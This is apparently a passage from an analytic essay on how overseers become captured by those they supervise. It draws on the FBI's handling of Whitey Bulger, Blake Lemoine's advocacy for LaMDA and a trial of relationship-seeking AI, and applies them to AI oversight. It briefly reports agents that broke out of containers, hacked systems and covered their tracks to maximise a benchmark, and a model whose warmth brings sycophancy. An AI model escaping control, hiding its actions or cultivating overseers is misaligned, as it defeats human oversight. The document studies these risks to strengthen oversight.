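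Agents and informants also ate together occasionally, sometimes at Morris's home. They exchanged gifts, and the dinners often seem to have marked shared successes, including the failure of the DEA's investigation. FBI rules required agents to report every contact with an informant, but there is only one report of what anyone discussed at these dinners and no record of the gifts. At one dinner in 1985, Morris told Bulger and Flemmi, "you can do anything you want as long as you don't 'clip' anyone."

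Connolly retired in 1990 but stayed in touch with his old squad. Through them he learned when a grand jury was due to indict Bulger in January 1995, and he warned Bulger, who fled. In 2002 a jury convicted Connolly of racketeering, obstruction of justice and making false statements, and he received a ten-year sentence. The same jury acquitted him of leaking the names of people who were then killed. In 2008 a Florida jury convicted him of second-degree murder over another killing linked to the gang.

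### Why nobody stopped it

The arrangement lasted about twenty years. For most of that time people around Connolly could see parts of it, but the FBI's secrecy kept them from putting the parts together. Agents regarded the promise of confidentiality to informants as sacred, and the FBI would not name its sources even to federal prosecutors. A former US Attorney in Boston testified that he would have expected the FBI to tell him to "go pound sand" if he had asked. In 1992 the FBI refused to tell prosecutors who were investigating Bulger whether he was an informant. It did not tell the US Attorney until 9 January 1995, one day before the main indictment.

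Complaints also tended to reach Connolly. When an agent received evidence in 1987 that city employees had illegally put up guardrails at a shop linked to Bulger, he consulted Connolly, learned that Bulger was a valuable informant and made no record of the complaint. The head of the organised crime section at FBI headquarters told Connolly about the DEA's investigation. Connolly was the last person who should have had this information, but both men probably thought he knew the most about Bulger.

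His superiors were in no better position to correct him. Morris, who became his supervisor, was as deeply involved as he was. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* (2005), which retells the case, cites Wolf's finding that one senior manager had considered only how productive the informant was, not the crimes he might be committing. Policy required the head of the office to consult the US Attorney personally before authorising crimes that carried a serious risk of violence, and to review them every 90 days, but he left this to the handler and the handler's immediate supervisor.

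In 1989 an imprisoned drug dealer, Joseph Murray, alleged that Connolly and another agent were selling information about electronic surveillance to Bulger and Flemmi. Two agents interviewed Murray but either did not ask him about the allegation or did not write down his answer. A manager then reported to headquarters that the allegation was unsubstantiated.

Wolf names agents and managers, up to headquarters level, who helped protect the informants. Many probably had no personal tie to Bulger and were protecting a colleague or a source their office valued, so they shouldn't all be counted as his recruits. But the effect on oversight was much the same, because an overseer who has changed sides can rely on help from colleagues who merely trust them.

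This was not limited to Boston in the 1980s. In a later case, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Findings of Misconduct by an FBI Special Agent in Charge* concluded that two senior managers had failed to ensure that agents followed the rules on informants in their contact with a known drug trafficker, had failed to report allegations of misconduct, and had prevented others from reporting them.

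### Loyalty, career and money

Connolly's behaviour clearly amounts to capture, meaning he came to serve the interests of people he was supposed to supervise. It is harder to establish whether Bulger recruited him, because Connolly had other reasons to behave as he did.

Connolly's career gave him one reason to protect Bulger. Bulger and Flemmi were helping the FBI win its most important fight, and Connolly was their handler. The FBI credited handlers with "statistical accomplishments", its term for the indictments, convictions and warrants their informants had contributed to. For much of the 1980s, a handler who cared only about his record could have protected Bulger as carefully as one who loved him.

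Money may also have been a factor. The Jamaica Observer reports that Connolly and a second agent, who testified under immunity, had taken bribes from the informants. Bribes would make the case look more like corruption than recruitment, although the two can go together. A person may accept a gift from a friend that they would refuse from a stranger, and feel more bound to the friend afterwards.

The 1995 leak is the best evidence of loyalty. Connolly had been out of the FBI for more than four years, so he had no record there to improve and no informant to keep in service. Wolf describes him as honouring his promise to protect the two men. Yet he also had a selfish reason to want Bulger out of reach, since a trial was likely to reveal what he had done. By then affection, obligation and fear of exposure all gave him reason to leak. Outsiders can't easily tell which of them moved him, and Connolly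 himself may not have been able to either.

He seems to have known whom he was dealing with. In 1998 a newspaper quoted him as saying, "The government put me in business with murderers." This makes him different from a convert who comes to believe that the movement is good. He may never have changed his mind about Bulger's character, only about how much it mattered compared with a shared enemy and an old tie. An overseer could similarly keep describing an AI system's faults accurately but stop acting on them.

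### Rules on second handlers and long relationships

The FBI already had a rule that might have helped, which required two agents to handle each informant. But Lindley DeVecchio, an agent in New York, was the only handler of the Mafia captain Gregory Scarpa from 1980 to 1992. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, a court found that DeVecchio had passed unauthorised information to Scarpa. When a manager closed Scarpa's file in March 1992 because of credible allegations that he was planning violence, DeVecchio insisted that Scarpa was not involved, and the FBI reopened the file about five weeks later. An agent working under DeVecchio grew suspicious that summer and began to withhold information from him, but he and other agents did not report their concerns to a senior manager until January 1994. The Justice Department decided in 1996 that prosecuting DeVecchio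 was not warranted.

The Bulger scandal led to much stricter rules. Under the *Department of Justice Guidelines Regarding the Use of Confidential Informants* (2001), a handler had to review each informant's suitability at least once a year, state how long the same agent had been handling the informant, and send the review to a manager for approval. After six years, a committee that included prosecutors from outside the FBI had to decide whether the informant could continue. A second officer had to be present when the handler gave the informant instructions or payment. The guidelines banned gifts unless a manager approved an exception in writing, and allowed agents to socialise with informants only as far as the work required.

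These rules added some outside oversight of the relationship, but they did not require a second person to attend ordinary meetings. They also required an agent to record how long a relationship had lasted without requiring anyone to end it. This is weaker than rotation, which moves people on a schedule and which banks and audit firms have tested more directly.

In 2004 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General examined 120 informant files from 12 FBI field offices and found at least one violation of the rules in 104 of them, or 87%. The figure does not represent all FBI informants, because staff deliberately chose files from riskier or more complicated categories, such as long-serving informants and those with permission to commit crimes. It also does not measure how many handlers had become too close to their informants. Most of the violations were missing, late or incomplete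 paperwork, and the FBI (2005) described them as "administrative non-compliance".

That description is fair but incomplete, because compliance with the annual review was worse than with most requirements. Of the 96 files that should have contained at least one of these reviews, 57 were missing one or more. Two of the 12 offices did not require the reviews. The review was where a manager would have seen that one agent had been handling the same person for ten years.

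Of the staff who coordinated the informant programme, 93% named paperwork among the complaints they heard most often from agents. The inspectors put more blame on poor training, a lack of standard forms and supervisors who faced no consequences when the rules were broken. One senior manager said that the staff in his office "spoon-fed" agents on compliance, but every file the inspectors examined there contained a violation. Federal prosecutors were mostly satisfied with what the FBI told them about its informants, although the review points out that they might not know when the FBI had failed to tell them something.

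The problem persisted. By 2019 the rules counted an informant as long-term after five years, and an agent needed approval to keep handling the same person after that. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management* (2019) found that the FBI had no automated way to document these approvals and had a backlog of long-term informants waiting for review. Staff who did the reviews told the auditors that the FBI discouraged them from recording their conclusions. The audit warned of "overly familiar and non-objective" relationships between handlers and informants.

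FBI officials replied that they did not consider length of service a useful sign of risk. They had a point, since Bulger and Scarpa are known because their cases became scandals, and two scandals cannot show how many long relationships stay proper. But the FBI offered no evidence that long relationships were safe either. In December 2020 the Attorney General approved changes that an FBI executive, Laycock, had proposed in *Proposed Revisions To The Attorney General Guidelines*. The changes replaced the committee's review of long-term informants with a review of a random sample of informants, which the FBI expected would show the committee a wider range of risks. But if the sample misses an informant, a handler can now keep that informant for many years without the committee ever looking at the relationship.

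### Prison officers

Prison officers spend their shifts among the people they supervise and control many of the things those people want. Some have sexual relationships with prisoners. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommended tougher laws against this. Federal criminal law at the time did not cover staff who had sex with federal prisoners in detention facilities run under contract. Where it did apply, sexual abuse of a prisoner by staff was only a misdemeanour if it involved no force, although most states already treated it as a felony. Congress made the offence a felony in 2006.

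A recommendation about penalties isn't evidence of how often such relationships occur or how they begin. It does show that the law regards the officer as the abuser, which is a reason for caution in using these cases as examples of recruitment. An officer has great power over a prisoner, so a prisoner who appears to have charmed an officer may have had little choice. In other cases the prisoner may well have set out to gain an ally. A sexual relationship alone doesn't show which of these happened.

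An officer in such a relationship who smuggles in a telephone might be acting out of love, for money or in exchange for sex. After the first broken rule, the officer might also continue out of fear, because the prisoner could threaten to report it. Only love comes close to recruitment as distinct from bribery or coercion, and an observer couldn't tell the motive from the smuggling alone.

The FBI has had similar trouble with its agents. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General cites an internal FBI study of agents dismissed between 1986 and 1999, which listed sexual relationships with informants and improper disclosure of information to them. Another agent resigned while under investigation for an inappropriate relationship with an informant. The agent had failed to document their contacts and had used an official position to help the informant's relative with legal and business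 matters. This case involved a personal tie, secrecy and official favours, but the summary of it does not establish which came first.

### How well the four conditions fit

Of the four conditions from the research on converts that seem most relevant to overseers, Connolly's case best fits the affective bond. As with most of the Buddhist converts, the personal tie came first. The two men's tie dated from childhood, long before either had anything to offer the other professionally. The prison cases all involve a personal relationship by definition, because that is what the law forbids, so they can't test whether such a bond matters.

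Intensive interaction fits this case less neatly. Connolly handled Bulger for fifteen years, but without the daily and hourly contact that Lofland and Stark described. During one three-year period when Flemmi was officially closed as an informant, the records list just over 40 contacts between him and his handler, slightly more than one a month. If these records are anywhere near complete, years of occasional contact can be enough when the two sides share a cause. Connolly's daily reminders of that cause came mostly from his fellow agents. Prison officers fit the condition better because they see the same prisoners shift after shift.

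There is little evidence for the other two conditions, a long-standing strain and a turning point. The only sign of strain in Connolly's life is a vague remark about childhood problems, which came from Bulger rather than Connolly. Connolly's transfer to Boston about a year before he recruited Bulger could count as a turning point, but the FBI routinely moves agents between offices, and hardly any of them go on to protect a gangster. Criminal charges against prison officers record the relationship but not what was happening in the officer's life before it. Neither case gives much reason to think that an employer could have identified the person at risk in advance.

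### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Much of what tied Connolly to Bulger has no equivalent in an AI system. A model did not grow up in the overseer's neighbourhood, can't share a meal with them, and has no history of helping their family. It also has no body, which rules out the physical side of the prison cases. Paying a bribe or frightening a witness would be harder for it than for a gangster. If these things largely explain why the overseers were won over, we can learn little about AI from the two cases.

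The professional rewards apply more easily to AI. The FBI valued Bulger most for his useful information, and an AI system can be extremely useful to the person who supervises it. An overseer whose projects go well because of one model has a reason to protect it, even without any affection for it. Managers who judge the overseer by results may share that reason, as Connolly's did.

Bulger had time to cultivate only a handful of agents, but an AI model can talk to a great many overseers at once, for as long as each of them likes. This weakens the case for simply adding a second handler. The FBI's two-agent protocol assumed that the second agent would not be part of the first one's relationship with the informant, but a single model could be building a relationship with both overseers. The second overseer would be more useful if they worked from the records and rarely spoke to the model.

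Those records are the employer's main advantage over the FBI. Agents dined with Bulger and Flemmi for years and left only one report of what they discussed. A company can keep everything an overseer and a model say to each other on its systems, and have someone who knows neither of them read it.

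## Blake Lemoine, the Google tester who took LaMDA's side

The clearest known case of a tester acting on behalf of an AI model happened at Google in 2022, and it is far better documented than the FBI's dinners with Bulger. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer, was testing LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), Google's system for building chatbots. He came to believe that LaMDA was a person, introduced it to a lawyer and published a confidential transcript of his conversations with it. Google fired him. Nothing in the record suggests that LaMDA intended any of this.

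### The job and the conversations

Lemoine joined Google in 2015 and worked mostly on search and personalisation. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), published in the Washington Post, reported that when the pandemic began, he wanted work with a clearer public benefit and moved to the company's Responsible AI group. In 2021, Google was checking whether LaMDA was safe enough for public products. Bias was one concern, and Lemoine's manager put him forward to help because he had invented an algorithm for reducing it. He told the news site Futurism in 2023 that evaluating LaMDA was part of his job for one quarter, and that he never belonged to the team that built it.

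In Mind Matters News' podcast interview *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024), Lemoine described testing LaMDA for bias by changing one detail at a time. He asked it to finish a story about a man applying for a bank loan, then changed the man's age or ethnicity to see whether the ending changed. He also asked what religion it would follow if it were a religious officiant in various places. For Israel, where any serious answer would show some bias, LaMDA chose the Jedi order. Lemoine reported the problems he found to the developers, who used them to retrain the model.

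Other conversations had little to do with the task. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), Lemoine talked to LaMDA about religion for his "own personal edification", and one day it told him it had a soul. In another conversation, he brought up Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells a robot to protect itself unless that conflicts with human orders or safety. Lemoine thought this was a way of building slaves. LaMDA asked how a butler differed from a slave, and he said a butler gets paid. LaMDA replied that it didn't need money because it was an AI. Lemoine told Tiku that this apparent awareness of its own needs "led me down the rabbit hole".

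Lemoine began the work in autumn 2021 and lost access in early June 2022, so his conversations with LaMDA lasted eight or nine months at most. None of the accounts gives the number of hours he spent on them.

### The transcript

In April 2022, Lemoine sent Google executives a memo, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, about whether the system could feel. Most of it is an interview assembled from nine chats, four by Lemoine on 28 March and five by an unnamed collaborator two days later. They shortened and reordered the material and edited some of their own questions, but kept LaMDA's wording. They linked the full text of every chat and invited anyone with access to the logs to check it.

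The interview was leading from near the start, when Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether that was true. LaMDA answered yes. Its later answers described loneliness, daily meditation and a fear of being turned off. When it wrote that it worried about people using it, Lemoine reassured it that he and his colleagues cared, and explained that the conversation was meant to convince more engineers that it was a person. LaMDA asked him to promise, and he promised to do everything he could to make sure others treated it well. LaMDA replied, "I like you, and I trust you."

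A model trained on human conversation could produce those lines just by continuing the story its questioners had begun, though on its own the exchange reads like an attempt at recruitment. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, argued that such systems imitate exchanges found in millions of sentences and can "riff on any fantastical topic". Tiku saw something similar when she visited Lemoine. She asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine told her, "You never treated it like a person," and coached her on phrasing, after which the conversation flowed.

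Lemoine's explanation of the failed attempt also applies to his successful ones. In the podcast interview, he described LaMDA as always trying to work out what the other person wants. He and his collaborator had also found that its personality could vary from one chat to the next, which makes a sustained plan to win him over even less likely. The case therefore best fits the idea that people recruit themselves, perhaps helped by a model trained to be agreeable.

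### The lawyer, the press and the dismissal

Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. Lemoine said one vice president laughed at him. He then took the matter outside the company.

*Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) summarises Lemoine's account of how LaMDA got a lawyer. Lemoine said that LaMDA asked for an attorney, that he invited one to his house, and that LaMDA retained the attorney after a conversation. He called himself "just the catalyst". He also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the attorney began making filings, though Google denied this, and that the attorney later backed off for fear of losing his licence. Only Lemoine has described LaMDA's request, so it is hard to tell how much his questions prompted it. He also spoke to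 a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google.

In early June, Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. Before losing access to his account, he emailed about 200 colleagues, calling LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asking them to take care of it, but nobody replied. Tiku's article came out that weekend, and Lemoine published the transcript, again under the title *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022). The magazine Dazed quotes him as saying he was only sharing a discussion he had had with "one of my coworkers".

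Google dismissed him on 22 July. PhilSTAR Life's *Google fires engineer who claimed AI chatbot is sentient* (2022) quotes the company as calling his claims "wholly unfounded" and saying it had spent many months trying to clarify this with him. Griffin's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI had become sentient* (2022) reports that Google justified the dismissal by accusing him of persistently violating its employment and data security policies, not by citing his belief.

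### Tension, turning point, bond and contact

There is little sign of a long-standing strain in Lemoine's life. Tiku describes him as an outlier at Google, religious and from the South, and he complained that the company treated AI ethicists like people who debug code. But many employees must have felt out of place or undervalued without befriending a chatbot. Tiku also suggests that he "may have been predestined to believe in LaMDA", pointing to his conservative Christian upbringing, his ordination as a mystic priest and his study of the occult, but this is easy to say in hindsight. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, had introduced him to new colleagues as "Google's conscience", and a manager choosing someone to test a chatbot for bias might have thought him ideal.

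Lemoine fits Lofland and Stark's description of a religious seeker much better. He was raised Catholic, became an atheist, returned to faith after spiritual experiences in college and took up Buddhist and Taoist practices. He told Tiku that he had concluded, as a priest, that LaMDA was a person, and only afterwards tried to prove it by experiment. Most of the Nichiren Shoshu converts had not been seekers, though, so his history may be better evidence about him than about overseers in general.

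The only obvious candidate for a turning point is his move to Responsible AI during the pandemic. He chose that move, and nothing suggests that it unsettled him. There are no reports of a bereavement, divorce or similar upheaval, but journalists may not have asked. The moments Lemoine picked out, the remark about a soul and the exchange about the butler, were part of the change of mind itself, like the turning points that the Nichiren Shoshu converts named.

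Lemoine's affective bond with LaMDA is easier to see. After losing access, he wrote on his blog, "I know you read my blog sometimes, LaMDA. I miss you." The record doesn't show whether his affection came before his belief, as it did for most converts. Lemoine says mainly that he was impressed by what LaMDA said, but he was looking back, and he already had both the belief and the affection by the time of the transcript. To separate the two, researchers would need to measure people's beliefs about AI consciousness before and after contact with a model, as some have since done.

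Lemoine had plenty of contact with LaMDA but, unlike the 1965 converts, seems to have had very little with people who shared his belief. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else claimed it appeared to be alive. Google's statement may overlook the collaborator, but the belief was clearly rare. Either long conversations with a model can partly replace a community of believers, or Lemoine was unusual enough not to need one, but a single case can't show which.

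### How far he went

Lemoine went through the first three of the five steps. He liked LaMDA, calling it the best research assistant he had ever had. He grew attached to it and came to believe it was sentient, and he still believed this in 2023.

Lemoine's loyalty to LaMDA is harder to judge. He promised to look after it, asked Google on its behalf to treat it as an employee, and risked his job. But he also argued that the public, not just Google, should have a say in what kinds of intelligent entities companies create, which someone could believe without caring about LaMDA.

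Lemoine also kept criticising LaMDA. Prater (2022), in *Google's AI chatbot*, reports that after Lemoine's dismissal he publicised its racial and religious bias. When he had asked it for an impression of a Black man from Georgia, for example, it had suggested getting fried chicken and waffles. He told Futurism he had also warned Google that LaMDA tended to psychoanalyse its users, which he considered dangerous. He wanted at least one extra restriction, that LaMDA refuse to teach children how to summon demons, treating it like a hazardous home experiment.

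The evidence on the fifth step, action in the job, is mixed. Lemoine used access his job gave him to advocate for LaMDA, but there is no sign that he softened a bias report, hid a fault or pressed for an early release. He claims that Google scrapped a release planned for autumn 2022 partly because of safety concerns he had raised. Most of this evidence comes from Lemoine himself. If it is accurate, he was not fully recruited, because he remained a critical tester of LaMDA while advocating for it.

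### Could he have been right to care?

Whether Lemoine's conduct looks foolish or admirable depends partly on what makes something conscious, which nobody has settled. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu write in *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* that his claims, if true, would mark a milestone in human history. If LaMDA had been able to suffer, promising to protect it would have been decent, and the vice president who laughed would have been in the wrong.

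The evidence in 2022 that LaMDA had feelings was weak. It consisted mainly of LaMDA's own statements, and LaMDA had learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. It told Lemoine that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. When the podcast's host objected that it had neither, Lemoine replied that he had asked LaMDA about this, and that it considered its developers friends and family. His reasoning was circular because he relied on LaMDA's statements to show that its statements were reliable.

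Companies now disagree openly about how to treat such questions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. In it, the company wrote, "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced in October, added rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, effective 12 November. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the ban as covering "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" with no discernible purpose. The ban exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction, and model testing and research, so a red-teamer can still treat a model harshly to see how it reacts.

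Anthropic reasons that if there is a real chance that a model's interests matter, a ban on pointless cruelty requires little sacrifice and might prevent a wrong. Someone can accept this without believing what the model says about its feelings or concluding that it should have more freedom.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sees enormous danger in model welfare. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, argues that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness may arise only in living things. He also calls Anthropic's position circular, because the company trains Claude on a document expressing doubt about Claude's moral status and Claude then expresses the same doubt. His main fear is that a system that has learned it may have rights could act as though it were entitled to them, and that people may be unable to control such a system if it is more capable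 than they are. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* reports that he added in December 2026 that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures.

He is right about the circularity, and overseers should take it seriously. A tester may see Claude's doubts about its own status as a discovery, even though they partly repeat a document the tester's employer wrote. This makes the model's testimony poor evidence, but it doesn't show that the model has no interests.

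The argument that welfare training makes AI agents harder to control is plausible but untested. Suleyman describes about 1,200 agents that, told to maximise a benchmark score, broke out of their containers, hacked into other systems and covered their tracks. He asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. The agents evidently did this without any such belief, so the incident shows that agents can be hard to control but leaves open whether welfare training would make the problem worse. The danger is more direct for human overseers, because a model that describes itself as wronged gives a sympathetic tester a reason to help it, whether or not the description is true.

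Lemoine was contradicting Google, but an Anthropic employee who worries about Claude's welfare is repeating the company's published position, so the worry is not in itself a sign of disagreement with the employer. The employee can raise it without choosing between the model and the company. That should make secret favours for the model less tempting, though it might also make them easier to excuse.

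### Telling dissent from capture

A test for capture should therefore look at how the overseer holds a belief about AI minds and what they do because of it, not whether the belief is correct. An overseer who is right about AI minds could start hiding faults to protect the model, while one who is wrong could still report every fault.

Secrecy is the most useful sign of a captured overseer, who has reasons to hide the evidence that a dissenter wants other people to examine. Connolly kept his dealings with Bulger out of the files, whereas Lemoine sent his memo to executives, supplied the raw chats and emailed 200 people. Lemoine looks much more like a dissenter by this measure, although it isn't clear whether he told his managers about the lawyer and the House committee beforehand.

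His record on contrary evidence is worse. He told Tiku, "I know a person when I talk to it," and when LaMDA replied to her that it was not a person, he treated the reply as flattery. LaMDA's answers couldn't test his belief if he took a yes as confirmation and blamed a no on the questioner. He also attributed much of the disagreement to religious belief, which made it easier to set aside what his critics said about how such models work. To his credit, he asked during the interview whether he might be projecting, called for experiments, and accepted in 2023 that he might be seeing properties the systems didn't have. By then he was leaning towards putting human-like AI "on the shelf" for 30 years. That would be an odd thing for a captured overseer to want, although he had been away from LaMDA for a year and his attachment may have faded.

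Lemoine breached his duty of confidentiality, but so have many whistleblowers, and he had raised his concerns with his managers first. A breach is stronger evidence of capture when it damages the oversight itself, for example when a tester fails to report a fault or warns a system about a coming test. Lemoine is not known to have done anything like that.

Overall, Lemoine looks more like an open dissenter with a poorly supported belief than a captured overseer. Employers should be careful about calling someone captured, because the label makes it easy to dismiss anyone who raises an awkward concern. Mitchell and her co-lead Timnit Gebru had warned, in a paper about the harms of large language models, that people would see minds in these systems. According to Tiku, Google pushed them out over the paper.

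Even on the kindest reading, Lemoine's promise to do everything possible for LaMDA would be a conflict of interest for anyone testing it, much like an auditor's promise to look after a client. By his account, the evaluation was part of his job for only one quarter, so it may have ended before he made the promise in March. If it hadn't, Google could have reassigned the testing as soon as it read the memo, without first deciding whether he was right.

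## A four-week randomised trial of AI that seeks a relationship

Nobody knows how Lemoine would have reacted to a colder chatbot, so his case can't show whether LaMDA's manner made him attached to it. An experiment can test whether a model's manner has this effect on people in general by randomly assigning them to warmer or colder versions of the same model. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial, in which UK adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or AISI.

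The trial studied relationship-seeking AI, which shows warmth, personality and personal interest to build a bond with the user. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, talked as if it had lived a life and gradually confided in the user. The least relationship-seeking version was cold and formal.

### Setting the dose

A language model produces a reply by converting the text it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passing them through a series of layers. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding another list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. A well-chosen vector changes one trait of the replies and leaves the model's other abilities much the same.

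Kirk and colleagues made a vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They had language models write roughly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

The researchers set the dose with a multiplier, λ. They changed the model's activations from *A* to *A* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector. At λ = +1 they added the whole vector, at +0.5 half of it, and at 0 none. At negative values they subtracted it. The trial used five doses from −1 to +1.

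The researchers steered the model instead of writing "be warm" in its instructions, which would have been simpler but easy for a user to undo. They simulated users who asked the model, partway through a conversation, to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the model seemed steadily warmer as the steering increased and stayed coherent.

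The vector did affect one other trait, sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy rose from 37% on the researchers' tests at λ = −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trial used. People who talked to a relationship-seeking model were therefore probably talking to one that also agreed with them more, and the trial can't separate the two influences. An overseer would probably encounter both traits together too, since earlier research found that training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic.

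### Who talked to the model, and about what

The main study enrolled a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the UK population in age, gender and race. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Participants earned a fixed hourly wage for conversations of five to ten minutes. Of those enrolled, 1,820 finished the four weeks.

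Each person kept the same dose throughout. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters, such as health, career and relationships, or UK policy, with the model arguing for a proposal. For half the participants, the model received summaries of their earlier chats, while for the others it started afresh every day.

Another 1,506 people had a single session with the model and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers randomised the dose within each study, but not which study people joined. This makes comparisons between a month of contact and a single session less reliable than comparisons between doses within the same study.

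### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of something, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may keep playing after the games have stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging they found the model. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

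In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding models, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because participants found the relationship-seeking models slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding models slightly more.

Separation distress, by contrast, grew by about 1.9 points a week across all the doses, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking models. The table gives the differences Kirk and colleagues found between relationship-seeking doses (λ above 0) and relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0), either averaged over the month or measured at its end.

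| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The model is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI systems seem conscious | +11.0 |
| The model understands me | +10.3 |
| The model is engaging | +7.4 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| The model is likeable | +5.4 |
| AI systems really are conscious and have feelings | +4.9 |
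| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| The model is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting grew over the month while liking faded. The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. On earlier Fridays the statement was about a weekend's break, so participants may have been sadder in week four because the separation was permanent, not because they had become more attached. The extra growth with relationship-seeking models was also barely significant (p = 0.045), and the average difference of 6 points is much better supported.

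The researchers also sorted participants by whether each participant's liking and wanting had gone up or down. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming. This counts any rise and any fall, however small, so it doesn't mean that 23% were becoming dependent. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. The difference was about one more person in every 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking model were compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

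Other parts of the relationship got worse. Participants felt less understood as the weeks went by, and the decline was faster with relationship-seeking models, though these models still scored higher on average. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with human relationships, in which the excitement also wears off but a healthy attachment deepens. A month with a relationship-seeking model did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health.

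If overseers react similarly, their enthusiasm for a model would be a poor guide to their attachment to it. An overseer could find the model tiresome by the fourth week and still be sorry to lose it.

### What made the tie stronger or weaker

The effects were strongest at a dose of +0.5. Participants found this moderately relationship-seeking version the most engaging, grew most attached to it and were most inclined to see it as a friend. The effects were weaker at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have lived a life may put people off in a similar way.

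Commercial models were already close to the moderate dose. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28. They suggest that training is partly responsible, because developers usually collect people's preferences after single interactions, when a relationship-seeking manner appeals most. Raters who judge one exchange at a time may therefore reward a style that users later tire of and that the raters' own colleagues become attached to.

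Talking about personal matters rather than policy also raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times the effect of the model's manner. This gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts more than doubled. An overseer who confides in the model during a long shift may be at more risk than one who only tests it, no matter how charming the model is.

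Memory of earlier chats made little difference. Participants noticed it but didn't like the model more for it. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI in general seem slightly more conscious (4.5 points). Kirk and colleagues think a relationship-seeking manner may create an illusion of being remembered, since people whose model had no memory still rated relationship-seeking versions as more personalised. An employer who wipes a model's memory between sessions may therefore gain less protection than expected. But the memory in this trial held only summaries of short chats over four weeks, and a detailed memory of years of shared work might have a larger effect.

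The shift in beliefs about consciousness is the finding most relevant to Lemoine's case. By the end of the month, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking model were more inclined to think that AI systems in general are conscious and can feel pleasure and pain, though most participants still thought they aren't. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief. All five doses used the same underlying model, and the researchers had changed little except its manner, so it is hard to see how the relationship-seeking versions could have offered better evidence of consciousness.

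The trial weakly supports the idea that the bond comes before the belief, as it did for most of Lofland and Stark's converts. Participants' view of their model as a tool or a friend settled within the first week, while the change in belief about consciousness appeared only among people with a month of contact. But the researchers asked about consciousness only once, at the end, so nobody knows when the belief changed.

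### The farewell test

People may describe their feelings loosely in a questionnaire, or give the answers they think the researchers want. Kirk and colleagues therefore ended the study by telling participants that the servers were about to shut down and letting them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing immediately. The pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took unpaid time.

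In the month-long study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. They had reported much more separation distress than the rest (an average of 66 points against 36), which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real. Some were no doubt just being polite, as people often are to machines, but politeness probably doesn't explain all the goodbyes, because the odds of one were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

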